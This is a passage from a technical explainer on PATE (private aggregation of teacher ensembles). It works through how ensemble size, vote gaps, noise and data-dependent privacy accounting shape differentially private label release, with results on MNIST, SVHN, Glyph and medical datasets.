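| 4 | 136 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 215 | 27% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 680 | 14% | 0.4 |

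At all four noise levels, the labels together carry about as much information as half of one correct label. Once the noise is larger than the lead, the information in each label shrinks roughly as 1/σ², while the number of labels the privacy budget allows grows as σ², so the total barely changes. Balle and Wang's tighter formula would allow about 2.4 times as many labels at each noise level, but together they would still be worth less than one and a half correct labels.

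Bun and Steinke also proved a limit that holds however the teachers vote. If a procedure has privacy loss a and its input consists of n separate parts, its output contains at most a·n² nats of information about that input. In PATE, the parts are the teachers' slices of data. With 250 teachers and ε = 0.1, the limit is 13.5 nats, equivalent to six correct labels. The tighter formula gives 33 nats, equivalent to 14 labels.

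The limit grows with the square of the number of teachers, and adding teachers also widens the vote gaps. If 2,500 teachers voted in the same proportions as the 250 in the worked example, every gap would be ten times as wide, and at σ = 680 each of the 100 labels would have a 78% chance of being correct.

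## How the number of teachers helps and then hurts

In the worked example, increasing the number of teachers from 250 to 2,500 recovered most of the labels at ε = 0.1, but only because the teachers voted in the same proportions as before. Real teachers would not, because the owner has a fixed number of private records, N, and with ten times as many teachers, each trains on a tenth of the data. Adding teachers improves the student's labels up to some ensemble size, while the higher vote counts outweigh the loss of data, and makes them worse beyond it.

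### How many teachers a given epsilon requires

Suppose the leading class is ahead of every rival by at least g·n votes. The erfc bound on the flip probability is then a sum of at most m − 1 equal terms:

q ≤ ((m − 1)/2) · erfc(g·n / (2σ)).

For positive t, erfc(t) is never larger than e^(−t²), so

q ≤ ((m − 1)/2) · exp(−g²n² / (4σ²)).

An owner who wants q to be at most some target β sets the right-hand side equal to β and solves for the lead:

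g·n = 2σ · √(ln((m − 1)/(2β))).

Putting in the small-ε formula for σ gives the ensemble size:

n ≈ 4 · √(L · ln(1/δ) · ln((m − 1)/(2β))) / (g·ε).

The number of teachers, n, grows in proportion to 1/ε, 1/g and the square root of the number of labels. The other quantities affect n much less because they appear inside logarithms. For example, going from 10 classes to 150 raises n by only 27% if the gap g stays the same.

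With 100 labels, δ = 10⁻⁵, a relative gap of 0.6 and a target of 5% flipped labels, the formula gives about 480/ε teachers. Dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images among them leaves each teacher with 125 images at ε = 1 (480 teachers) and about 12 at ε = 0.1 (4,800 teachers).

These counts are somewhat too high because the sum counts some flips twice. An exact calculation, with 64% of the votes for the leader and 4% for each of the nine rivals, gives about 395 teachers at ε = 1 and 3,900 at ε = 0.1. Balle and Wang's tighter calibration of the noise lowers these numbers to about 300 and 2,500, which still leaves each teacher at ε = 0.1 with only 24 images.

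The owner does not always control n. If twenty hospitals each train one teacher on their own patients' records, the winning label's lead cannot exceed 20 votes. At ε = 1, Gaussian noise would overturn a unanimous yes-or-no vote 2% of the time if the student needed one label, and 42% of the time if it needed 100.

### Why the gap cannot stay at 60%

The calculation for ε = 0.1 assumed that teachers with 12 images agree as well as teachers with hundreds. The right digit needs at least 64% of the votes to lead the runner-up by 60% of the teachers. Twelve images drawn at random cover only about seven of the ten digits on average, and a teacher cannot recognise a digit missing from its slice. The teachers would have to be right 89% of the time on the digits they had seen to reach 64% overall, with fewer than two examples of each on average. In the 2016 experiments, teachers with about 24 examples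 of each digit were right 84% of the time.

Adding teachers to make up for the smaller gap leaves each teacher with even fewer images. A gap of 0.4 requires 7,200 teachers with 8 images each, and a gap of 0.2 requires 14,400 teachers with 4 each. Keeping 125 images per teacher at ε = 0.1 would require 600,000 images, ten times as many as MNIST's training set has.

Adding teachers can be worth some loss in their individual accuracy. At a fixed ε and number of labels, the noise scale σ does not depend on the number of teachers n, so a label's protection from the noise depends on the winning lead in votes, g·n. This lead grows as long as g falls by a smaller factor than n rises. If doubling the ensemble lowers g from 0.6 to 0.5, the lead still grows by two-thirds, and it shrinks only if g drops below 0.3. The best ensemble for a small ε can therefore consist of teachers too inaccurate to be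 useful on their own.

Thin slices do a second kind of damage, which no reduction in noise can repair. On some examples the teachers' most common answer becomes wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning*, give a bound for two classes. If each teacher has a chance of at most 0.5 − ξ of being wrong on an example, the majority of n independent teachers is wrong with probability at most e^(−2nξ²). With a 40% chance of error per teacher, 250 teachers together are wrong less than 0.7% of the time. By symmetry, if each teacher has a 60% chance of error, the majority is almost always wrong, and adding teachers makes it more reliably wrong. Cutting the slices pushes some examples from one side of 50% to the other. Examples from rare classes are likely to cross first, because many slices then hold few records of the class or none. (A later section reports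 a test on imbalanced data.)

### What happened with 250 teachers and with 5,000

Papernot and colleagues chose the number of teachers for their 2016 experiments by splitting the training images into more and more parts and measuring how accurate the separate teachers remained. They settled on 250 for both datasets. The table lists the accuracies given earlier for these ensembles alongside the amount of data each teacher had.

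| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Training images per teacher | 240 | about 2,400 |
| One model trained on all the images, without privacy | 99.18% | 92.8% |
| Average single teacher | 83.86% | 83.18% |
| Vote of 250 teachers with Laplace noise of scale 20 | 93.18% | 87.79% |

Splitting the data lowered the average teacher's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on MNIST and 10 on SVHN. Combining the teachers' votes recovered 9 of those points on MNIST and 5 on SVHN. The SVHN teachers had ten times as many images as the MNIST teachers but were no more accurate, because photographed house numbers are harder to read. The number of records a teacher needs depends on the task, and so does the largest workable ensemble.

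The team also measured the gap between the two most popular labels in ensembles of 10, 100 and 250 teachers. Averaged over the test images, the gap stayed above 60% of the teachers as the ensemble grew. The average lead therefore rose from at least 6 votes to at least 150, so at 250 teachers the benefit of more votes still far outweighed the harm of giving each teacher less data. But some votes are closer than the average, and an image whose top two labels are separated by 10% of the teachers needs six times as many teachers as one with a 60% gap to get the same protection.

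The 2018 experiments on Glyph could test much larger ensembles because the dataset is about a thousand times the size of MNIST. Papernot and colleagues divided its 65 million images among 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 teachers, which gave each teacher between 650,000 and 13,000 images. They measured label accuracy and the total epsilon for 4,000 queries, as in their comparison of LNMax with GNMax. Larger ensembles tolerated more noise and reached a given label accuracy at a lower epsilon. They note that this requires each teacher to have enough data to learn a good model. Even in the largest ensemble, each teacher had on average about 87 images of each of the 150 symbols, so the test covered only the range where more teachers help.

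One of the Glyph students learned from labels produced with noise of σ = 100, which is too much for a small ensemble. With 150 classes, 100 teachers who all agreed would produce the right label only 6% of the time, while 500 would produce it 98% of the time. For 4,000 Glyph labels, a 5% flip rate and a gap of 0.6 (an assumption carried over from the digits), the ensemble-size formula gives about 4,900 teachers at ε = 1, close to the largest ensemble in the test. At ε = 0.1 it gives 49,000 teachers with about 1,300 images each, or nine per symbol.

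Large ensembles also take more computation to train. Each Glyph teacher was a 32-layer network trained for 40,000 steps, so training 5,000 teachers took 200 million steps, fifty times as many as 100 teachers would take.

### A check on the formula

If the relative gap is about the same, the formula implies that the damage from noise depends only on n·ε/√L. Experiments by Liu and colleagues, run for another purpose, allow a rough check. They trained linear classifiers on several two-class datasets and chose the number of teachers so that each had about 100 records. This gave about 65 teachers and 163 public examples to label for a mushroom dataset, and about 578 teachers and 1,447 public examples for a text collection called real-sim. The last column compares each student with one that learned from the same votes without noise.

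| Dataset | ε | n·ε/√L | Accuracy lost to noise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.5 | 2.5 | 33.6 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 5.1 | 22.4 |
| real-sim | 0.5 | 7.6 | 18.8 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| real-sim | 1 | 15.2 | 6.8 |
| real-sim | 2 | 30.4 | 2.1 |

The formula correctly predicts the order of the losses, even where rows from the two datasets alternate. The larger ensemble lost less accuracy at ε = 0.5 than the smaller one did at ε = 1, although it had to label nine times as many examples. Two datasets are not much evidence, since the tasks differ in difficulty and probably in how well the teachers agree. A third dataset, of census records, doesn't help because the student reached only 56% accuracy on it even without noise.

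### Medical records, plentiful and scarce

In an appendix to the 2016 paper, Papernot and colleagues used PATE to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They split 34,104 hospital records among 250 random forests, about 136 records each, and used 500 noisy labels to train the student, also a random forest. The student reached 93.94% accuracy at ε = 1.44, compared with 93.81% for a forest trained on all the records without privacy. The difference is about eight of the 6,352 test patients and could easily be chance, but splitting the data 250 ways did no measurable harm. On census records, with about 130 per teacher, the student reached 83% at ε = 2.66, compared with 85% without privacy.

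Many medical datasets are far smaller. Krueger's bachelor's thesis, *Application and Evaluation of Differential Privacy in Health Data Classification Tasks* (2020), applied PATE to the Pima diabetes dataset, which has 768 patients, 231 of them set aside for testing. Krueger tried ensembles of 2 to 20 teachers. A PATE model with few teachers reached 76% accuracy at ε = 2.16, compared with 83% for a model trained without privacy. Of the 231 test patients, 159 did not have diabetes, so predicting "no diabetes" for everyone would be 69% accurate. PATE improved on that baseline by about 7 percentage points, half the improvement of the model trained without privacy.

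Krueger found that small ensembles agreed more often but withstood less noise, and that teachers with little data overfitted. Under simple worst-case accounting, spreading ε = 2.16 over five labels requires Laplace noise with a scale of 4.6 votes. This much noise would overturn a unanimous vote of five teachers 26% of the time and a unanimous vote of twenty 2% of the time. But twenty teachers would have had fewer than 27 patients each. An epsilon as low as 2.16 with so few teachers must come from labeling very few examples, or from accounting that counts less privacy loss when the teachers agree.

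With a few hundred patients, no ensemble size works well at a small epsilon. The owner would need a method that does not split the data, such as those described in a later section.

### What theorems say about the amount of data

The formula for n takes the gap as given, but a theorem about PATE has to derive the gap from the number of records each teacher gets. The results below do this for binary classification, with teachers that choose the best-fitting classifier from a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers. A more flexible class needs more data. Flexibility is measured here by the VC dimension, V, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers from the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on p features, V is p + 1.

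*Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) contains the first such guarantees for this kind of training. Instead of GNMax, it releases votes with a rule based on the sparse vector technique, which a later section explains. This rule uses up privacy budget mainly on questions that divide the teachers. The number of teachers is proportional to √T/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the largest number of such questions the rule allows.

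Suppose each teacher gives a particular answer to a question with probability at least 3/4. In a large enough ensemble, at least two-thirds of the n teachers then give that answer, so it leads every other answer by at least n/3 votes. The ensemble only has to be large enough for n/3 to exceed the noise, which scales as √T/ε.

If each teacher makes at most B mistakes on the L questions, then fewer than 3B questions are divided, meaning that more than a third of the teachers get them wrong. This is because the n teachers make at most nB mistakes in total, and each divided question accounts for more than n/3 of them. On all the other questions, at least two-thirds of the teachers are right and the released label is correct.

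From this, Bassily and colleagues obtain the amount of private data needed for a student with an error rate of order α. If some classifier in the class is perfect, and apart from constants and logarithms, it is

N ≈ V^(3/2) / (α^(3/2) · ε).

Without privacy, about V/α records would be enough. Halving epsilon doubles the private data needed, just as in the MNIST calculation.

The theorem is a guide to how the required number of teachers scales, not to its actual size. For 100 labels at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with only one question that divides the teachers, the constants in the proof give a requirement of about 8,300 teachers, compared with the 480 calculated above.

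The guarantee weakens when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one has error γ, the counting argument allows private labels to be wrong up to about 3γ of the time. The best ordinary models for the census task are wrong about 15% of the time, so up to about 45% of the private labels could be wrong, which is barely better than random guessing. Yet PATE students trained on the same census data came within two points of the non-private model. Liu and colleagues set out to explain why the students did better than the guarantee suggests.

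### Why agreement matters more than correct answers

They explain that the teachers only have to agree with one another, not with the true labels, and that they would naturally agree on h*, the best classifier in the class. Where h* is wrong because the data is noisy, the teachers can make the same errors and the vote still reproduces h*.

For this to happen, a teacher that is nearly as accurate as h* must also make nearly the same predictions. The Tsybakov noise condition, a standard assumption in learning theory, puts this into a formula. For every classifier h in the class,

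Pr[h(x) ≠ h*(x)] ≤ η · (error of h − error of h*)^τ,

where η is a constant and τ lies between 0 and 1. With τ = 1, a classifier whose error is within one point of the best can differ from it on at most η percent of inputs. With τ = 0, it can differ on any number of them. The condition can hold with τ = 1 even for very noisy data. Liu and colleagues give the case in which every label agrees with h* with probability 0.6 and is flipped otherwise. The best classifier is then wrong 40% of the time, but the teachers can still learn to agree on it.

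For PATE with Gaussian noise, Liu and colleagues set the number of teachers at

n = 6·√(ln(2N)) · (√(L·ln(1/δ)) + √(L·ln(1/δ) + εL)) / ε,

which again grows as √L/ε. This choice keeps the noise below n/6 except with probability 1/N. The noisy majority can then differ from h* only if at least a third of the teachers do. By Markov's inequality, the chance of that is at most three times the average teacher's rate of disagreement with h*. For 100 labels and 60,000 records at ε = 1, the formula gives about 1,420 teachers, three times as many as the earlier estimate, because it has to cover nearly every draw of the noise.

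The student's error then exceeds that of h* by at most about

V/L + (V·√L / (N·ε))^(τ/(2 − τ)).

The term V/L is the error from learning on only L labels. The other term comes from the teachers, each of which gets less data as the ensemble grows to protect more labels. Requesting more labels lowers the first term and raises the second, so there is a best number of labels. When public examples are plentiful, it is therefore better to leave some unlabelled.

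For τ = 1, the best number of labels L grows as (N·ε)^(2/3), and the matching number of teachers grows as N^(1/3)/ε^(2/3). An owner who cuts epsilon to a tenth therefore does best with 4.6 times as many teachers and 4.6 times fewer labels. Even after both adjustments, the bound on the student's extra error is 4.6 times as high. The amount of private data N and epsilon enter the bound only as the product N·ε, so cutting epsilon to a tenth raises the bound as much as cutting the data to a tenth.

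Liu and colleagues proved a faster rate for the sparse vector rule than for plain Gaussian noise. For τ = 1, the rule reduces the private data needed from V^(3/2)/(α^(3/2)·ε) to V^(3/2)/(α·ε), a factor of about 4.5 when the extra error α is 5%. However, they found that the Gaussian version performed better on datasets of realistic size, and they used it in their experiments.

### When the vote misses the best classifier

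Without a condition of this kind, voting can fail no matter how much data there is. Liu and colleagues show this with an example that has four equally common inputs, all with true label 1, and a class of three classifiers.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Classifier B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Classifier C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
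| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |

The three classifiers are equally good, so each teacher picks one roughly at random. On inputs 2, 3 and 4, about two-thirds of the teachers vote for the wrong label. The gap between the two labels is about a third of the votes, so noise is unlikely to change the result in a large ensemble, and adding teachers only makes the wrong result more certain.

In this example the student avoids the damage if it also has to choose among A, B and C. Each matches the voted labels on three of the four inputs, so the student ends up with 50% error, the same as the teachers. This changes if the class also includes a classifier D that answers 1, 0, 0, 0. No teacher with enough data would choose D, since it is wrong 75% of the time, but the student does because D fits the voted labels perfectly. The same thing can happen at ordinary error rates. If input 1 makes up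 70% of the data and the others 10% each, A, B and C are wrong 20% of the time and the student 30%.

An exact tie like this is unusual, but a near-tie can have the same effect when each teacher has little data. If A were wrong 18% of the time and B and C 20%, teachers with plenty of data would all choose A, and A would win the vote. A teacher with 125 records cannot reliably tell them apart, because chance alone moves an error rate measured on so few records by more than three points. A large ensemble can therefore hurt in a way that the size of the gap does not reveal.

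One remedy is to break the tie before the teachers train. Nandi and Bassily (*Privately Answering Classification Queries in the Agnostic PAC Model*, 2019) draw a random subset of the private records and use a differentially private procedure to select one classifier that fits it well. They replace the subset's labels with that classifier's predictions and train the teachers on the relabeled data. Because the classifier fits the new labels perfectly, the teachers converge on it. The released labels are wrong at most γ + α of the time, without the factor of 3.

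The table lists how much private data each theorem requires, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last row gives the amount needed for L accurate labels, and the other rows give the amount needed for an accurate student.

| Theorem | Assumption | Private records needed | Growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassily and colleagues | A perfect classifier exists | V^(3/2) / (α^(3/2)·ε) | 1/ε |
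| Bassily and colleagues | None; error can be a multiple of γ | V^(3/2) / (α^(5/2)·ε) | 1/ε |
| Liu and colleagues, Gaussian noise | Noise condition with τ = 1 | V^(3/2) / (α^(3/2)·ε) | 1/ε |
| Liu and colleagues, sparse vector | Noise condition with τ = 1 | V^(3/2) / (α·ε) | 1/ε |
| Nandi and Bassily | None | V/(α²·ε) · max(1, √L·α^(3/2)/ε) | 1/ε for few labels, 1/ε² for many |

Nandi and Bassily's bound grows as 1/ε up to about ε²/α³ labels and as 1/ε² beyond that. For α = 5%, the change comes at 8,000 labels when ε = 1 and at 80 when ε = 0.1, so a student that needs a few hundred labels faces the 1/ε² growth at the smaller ε.

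The relabelling step also needs a lot of data and computation. The subset contains a fraction ε/(3 + e^(ε+3)) of the private records, which is 1.7% at ε = 1 and 0.4% at ε = 0.1. With 60,000 records and ε = 0.1, the teachers would share about 240. The selection step must also consider every distinct way the class can label the subset, and a flexible class has far too many to list. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a practical algorithm that relies only on ordinary training can always approach the best classifier when none is perfect.

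## Why agreement among teachers lowers the cost, and when it stops helping

The worst-case privacy loss per label, λ/σ², doesn't depend on how the teachers vote. But if 240 of 250 teachers choose "7", PATE will almost certainly output "7" whatever any one teacher does, so the label reveals very little about that teacher's records. A data-dependent bound, calculated from the actual votes, gives a lower privacy loss for such labels.

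### How the bound works

Papernot and colleagues proved the original version for LNMax in 2016. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any label by at most e^(2γ). The proof compares the probability of each label before and after the change, with q again the flip probability:

- If LNMax announces the leading label, the two probabilities are nearly equal. The other labels had a combined probability of q before the change and have at most e^(2γ)·q after it, so the ratio for the leading label is at most (1 − q)/(1 − e^(2γ)·q), which is close to 1 when q is small.
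- If LNMax announces another label, the ratio can be as high as e^(2γ), but this happens only with probability q.

RDP averages over these outcomes, so the cost of one label at order λ is at most

ρ = (1/(λ − 1)) · log[ (1 − q) · ((1 − q)/(1 − e^(2γ)·q))^(λ−1) + q · e^(2γ(λ−1)) ].

As q approaches zero, so does ρ. In practice the owner calculates an upper bound on q from the vote counts and uses it in the formula. This is safe as long as q is below 1/(e^(2γ) + 1), just under a half, because the formula increases with q over that range. For the worked vote (170 votes to 20) with a Laplace scale of 20, the privacy loss at order 9 is 0.0019, compared with 0.045 in the worst case.

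GNMax needs a different theorem because Gaussian noise has no pure epsilon limit to take the place of 2γ. In 2018 Papernot and colleagues used the RDP guarantees at two other orders instead, ε₁ at order μ₁ and ε₂ at order μ₂. If μ₁ is at least λ and q is small enough, then

ρ = (1/(λ − 1)) · log[ (1 − q) · A^(λ−1) + q · B^(λ−1) ],

A = (1 − q) / (1 − (q·e^(ε₂))^((μ₂−1)/μ₂)),  B = e^(ε₁) / q^(1/(μ₁−1)).

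A and B play the same roles as the two ratios in the Laplace proof. The best orders for GNMax are μ₂ = σ·√ln(1/q) and μ₁ = μ₂ + 1. Writing r for √ln(1/q) and substituting these values simplifies the expressions to

A = (1 − q) / (1 − e^(−(r − 1/σ)²)),  B = e^(2r/σ + 1/σ²).

The exponential in A limits how likely a flip can become after one record changes. For the worked vote at σ = 35, the bound on q is 0.53%, and changing one teacher's vote can raise it to at most 0.61%.

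When q is large, the theorem's bound on privacy loss can be higher than λ/σ². Both bounds are valid, so the owner uses the smaller one for each query.

### Cheap and expensive queries

Here is the privacy loss from one label for three votes by 250 teachers on ten classes, with σ = 35 and Rényi order λ = 13, which is close to the best order for 100 labels in the worst case. The worst-case loss per label is 0.0106.

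| Vote | Bound on q | Cost of the label | Share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 for the leader, the other 10 spread evenly | 0.0006% | 0.0000065 | 0.06% |
| 170 to 20, the other 60 spread evenly (the worked vote) | 0.53% | 0.0024 | 23% |
| 110 to 90, the other 50 spread evenly | 49% | 0.0106 | 100% |

The split vote uses about as much of the privacy budget as 1,600 near-unanimous ones. Papernot and colleagues point out that the labels from such queries are also the most likely to be wrong. On Glyph, they suspect that many of these queries were mislabelled images, outliers that the teachers tend to disagree about.

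Agreement among teachers can greatly reduce the total privacy loss for a whole set of labels. The text of the 2018 paper gives data-dependent totals below 1 for both Glyph students, compared with worst-case totals of 8.42 and 10.14, but its results table lists 2.03 for one student and 0.837 for the other. The table's figures still amount to a four- or fivefold reduction for one student and at least a tenfold reduction for the other, partly because a filter left unlabelled many of the images that divided the teachers.

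The 2016 totals were higher than necessary because Papernot and colleagues calculated privacy loss only for values of λ − 1 up to 8. The conversion term, ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1), is then at least 1.44 for δ = 10⁻⁵, however well the teachers agree. The diabetes student's epsilon was exactly 1.44, so its 250 teachers must have been nearly unanimous on almost all of the 500 patients they labelled. If they were fully unanimous, using values of λ − 1 around 60 would have lowered the total to about 0.24. The same term accounts for at least 1.44 of the 2.04 reported for MNIST.

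### Why more noise ends the discount

More noise lowers the worst-case privacy loss but raises q, so agreement among teachers reduces the loss by less. The table shows the total privacy loss for 100 labels if every vote is like the one in the worked example, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and the best order for each σ.

| σ | Total ε, worst case | Total ε, counting agreement | Chance that each label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
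| 20 | 3.6 | 0.44 | over 99.99% |
| 35 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| 45 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 96% |
| 69 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 77% |
| 137 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |

At σ = 35, accounting for agreement among teachers halves the total epsilon. With a privacy budget of 1, labels can therefore be 99.5% accurate, whereas worst-case accounting would require σ = 69 and reduce label accuracy to 77%. From σ = 45 upward, agreement no longer reduces epsilon, so lowering it requires more noise.

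Between σ = 20 and σ = 45, adding noise raises the total epsilon. Redberg, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Generalized PTR*, saw a milder form of this with 400 teachers on MNIST. They calculated the privacy loss for 200 labels on images where the leading class had more than 150 votes. As they increased σ, the worst-case privacy loss fell while the data-dependent loss barely changed, though the data-dependent loss stayed lower over a wide range of σ. On images where no class had more than 150 votes, the two were closer.

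Using very little noise and relying on agreement, as the table seems to suggest, fails if some of the votes are close. A split vote gets no discount, so halving σ quadruples its privacy cost. Suppose ten of the 100 votes are split 110 to 90 and the rest look like the worked vote. The lowest total cost the owner can reach with the discount is then 0.91, at σ = 27. A lower total requires a σ above 76, where every vote has the full cost of λ/σ².

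There is also a limit to what low noise can achieve when every vote is clear. The privacy loss from a label is negligible only at orders up to about a quarter of the vote gap, and the conversion term is larger at low orders, so the total ε cannot fall much below 4·ln(1/δ)/gap. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 0.31 for the worked vote and 0.18 for 250 unanimous teachers. Reaching ε = 0.1 through agreement would require the leading label to be more than 460 votes ahead on every query.

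### The critical flip probability

For each σ and λ, the data-dependent bound is lower than λ/σ² only when q, the erfc bound on a query's flip probability, is below a critical value q₀. At σ = 35 and λ = 13, q₀ is 3.5%. Other values of λ raise it to about 5% at most, and it changes little with σ over the range considered here. Teacher agreement therefore lowers the privacy bound for a query only if q is below about 5%.

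Because that bound sums over all the rival classes, more classes require a wider gap. The table gives the smallest gap that reduces the privacy loss, and the number of teachers needed to produce it if they all agree. The noise levels are the worst-case ones for 100 labels.

| Classes | Gap needed | Unanimous teachers needed at σ = 69 (ε = 1) | At σ = 680 (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3σ | 160 | 1,600 |
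| 10 | 3.6σ | 250 | 2,400 |
| 150 | 4.8σ | 330 | 3,300 |

With 250 teachers and ten classes, a unanimous vote is right at the limit of qualifying for the data-dependent analysis at σ = 69, and it falls far short at higher noise. Papernot and colleagues warn that with many classes and few teachers, even a unanimous vote can fail to qualify, and then the analysis never applies. Their code has to check for this case first.

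Real ensembles need to be even larger. If the top class leads the runner-up by 60% of the votes, a ten-class task at σ = 680 needs about 4,100 teachers. That is too many for MNIST, because each teacher would have only 15 training images.

Glyph had enough data to train 5,000 teachers. With σ = 100, a lead of about 480 votes, less than a tenth of the ensemble, is enough to reduce the privacy loss. On the same task, agreement among only 100 teachers could not reduce it with σ above 21.

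### Publishing an epsilon that depends on the votes

An epsilon calculated from private votes can itself reveal something about the private data. If changing one patient's record raises epsilon, anyone who sees the value learns something about that patient.

Because epsilon depends on the private data, the owner can add noise to it before publishing it. The owner usually scales this noise to the global sensitivity, which is the largest change in epsilon that one record could cause in any possible dataset. The global sensitivity is large here because one altered teacher may vote differently on every query. The local sensitivity, which considers only changes to the actual dataset, is often far smaller. But Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* that the owner cannot simply use it to set the noise, because it also depends on the data.

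Smooth sensitivity, which Nissim and colleagues introduced together with subsample-and-aggregate, is a compromise. It looks at datasets at every distance k from the real one, where k is the number of changed records, and gives less weight to those further away:

SS(D) = max over k of e^(−bk) · (largest local sensitivity within k changes of D).

Changing one record can then change SS by a factor of at most e^b, so noise scaled to SS reveals little. Papernot and colleagues showed how to calculate SS for GNMax. The privacy loss from a query changes fastest when q is near q₀, so their algorithm looks for the most sensitive tally it can reach by changing k votes. For a clear vote, it moves k votes from the leader to the runner-up. For a split vote, it moves votes to the leader from its closest rivals. If q is far from q₀ for most queries, smooth sensitivity is small.

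For an MNIST student with about 283 labels, the RDP cost was 1.18 at order 14, which they convert to an epsilon of 2.00. Protecting the published figure adds 0.52, for a total of 2.52. The owner then publishes 2.52 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.385, so the published number falls between about 1.8 and 3.3 in 95% of cases. (The conversion divides ln(1/δ) by λ, where the paper's own theorem has λ − 1. With that corrected, the two totals are 2.07 and 2.59.)

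| Student | ε before protecting the figure | Total ε, including that protection | Standard deviation of the added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.385 |
| SVHN | 4.96 | 5.45 | 0.350 |
| Census records | 1.68 | 2.09 | 0.263 |
| Glyph | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.152 |
| Glyph, two rounds of queries | 0.837 | 1.00 | 0.081 |

The increases range from 10% to 26%. Papernot and colleagues call the results somewhat optimistic, because they tuned some settings with full access to the private data.

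Redberg and colleagues raise the more basic objection that differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while a data-dependent epsilon describes only the one at hand. With very little noise, a set of clear votes has a low data-dependent epsilon, but the same procedure would expose a single record if a vote were nearly tied. The formal privacy guarantee for the labels is therefore still the worst-case epsilon, even if the lower figure is published safely. The published figure can also be lower than the true value, since the noise added to it is as likely to be negative as positive.

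Their solution is to make the release of the student depend on a private test:

1. The owner fixes a budget before looking at the cost.
2. The owner calculates the data-dependent cost and its smooth sensitivity, then adds noise and a safety margin, so that the result is almost certainly higher than the true cost.
3. If the result is within the budget, the owner releases the student. Otherwise the owner releases nothing.

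The student's formal guarantee is then the budget plus the privacy loss from the test. In the MNIST experiment, this total was between the data-dependent and worst-case figures when the teachers agreed. With low agreement and heavy noise, worst-case accounting gave a better result than the test.

Many comparisons quote PATE's data-dependent epsilon without adding the noise needed to publish it safely. The 2016 paper did so openly, noting that the noise would have a scale below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN. The main results table of the 2018 paper also lists values without this protection. PATE-GAN, a later method that uses PATE to generate synthetic data, outputs its epsilon without any noise, according to *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (2024). In *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (2023), Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz say that PATE's figures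 need the smooth-sensitivity step before they can be compared with those of methods such as DP-SGD, whose privacy loss does not depend on the data. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) avoids the problem by using the worst-case privacy loss for every query, so its reported epsilon reveals nothing about the private data but is not reduced when teachers agree.

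## How the student can buy fewer and better labels

The privacy loss from training a student depends on how many labels it needs and how strongly the teachers agree on them. The owner can train the student mostly on unlabelled data, so that it needs few labels, and can choose which examples the teachers label.

### Learning mostly from unlabelled images

The 2016 students for MNIST and SVHN used the semi-supervised method of Salimans and colleagues, which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into artificial images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. For a task with ten classes, the discriminator has eleven outputs, one for each class and one for artificial images. Its training has three parts:

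- It should put a real image that has a label from the teachers in the labelled class.
- It should put a real image without a label in any of the ten classes, but not in the eleventh.
- It should put an artificial image in the eleventh class.

The trained discriminator is the student. Only the teacher-labeled images in its training use privacy budget, and it can also train on thousands of unlabeled and generated images. Papernot and colleagues noted that no formal result explained why the method works so well.

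"Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data" reports results for two students on each dataset, trained using 250 teachers and Laplace noise with a scale of 20 votes. On MNIST, 100 labels gave 98.00% accuracy at ε = 2.04, and 1,000 labels gave 98.10% at ε = 8.03. The extra 900 labels nearly quadrupled ε and gained one more correct answer on the 1,000-image test set.

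On SVHN, 500 labels gave 82.72% accuracy at ε = 5.04, and 1,000 labels gave 90.66% at ε = 8.19. Both students' labels came from the same teachers with the same noise, so the eight-point difference must come from the number of labels. The PATE students did about as well as students that Salimans and colleagues trained on the same numbers of correct labels, although about one in eight of the PATE labels was wrong. The student needed more than 50 labels per digit to classify house numbers well, although ten per digit were enough for handwritten digits.

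Students differ in whether and how they use unlabelled data. For Glyph, Papernot and colleagues found in 2018 that virtual adversarial training worked better than the generator method. Virtual adversarial training looks for the small change to an image that would most alter the student's prediction, then trains the student to keep its prediction the same despite that change. The students for census records were random forests, which learned from labelled examples alone.

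In 2016, Papernot and colleagues also tried to get more information from each query through distillation, in which the student learns from the share of votes for every class instead of just the winner. With 50 SVHN teachers and no noise, this raised accuracy a little, but they judged the gain too small to justify the loss of privacy from revealing all the shares.

### Leaving contested examples unlabelled

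Confident-GNMax, introduced in 2018, refuses to label an example if too few teachers agree on it. It handles each query as follows:

1. It finds the number of votes for the leading class.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to that number and compares the result with a threshold.
3. If the result is below the threshold, it returns no label, and the student drops the example.
4. Otherwise it runs ordinary GNMax, adding fresh noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every vote count and announcing the winner.

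The check needs noise because even a refusal reveals something about the votes. Changing one record alters the leading count by at most one vote, so a check has a Rényi privacy loss of at most λ/(2σ₁²) at order λ, compared with λ/σ₂² for an answer. Every query adds the loss from a check, but only queries that pass add the loss from an answer, so the owner makes σ₁ much larger than σ₂. For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues used σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40, so the bound for a check is about 1/28 of the bound for an answer. At order 14, the student's 640 checks account for 0.20 of its total Rényi privacy loss of 1.18.

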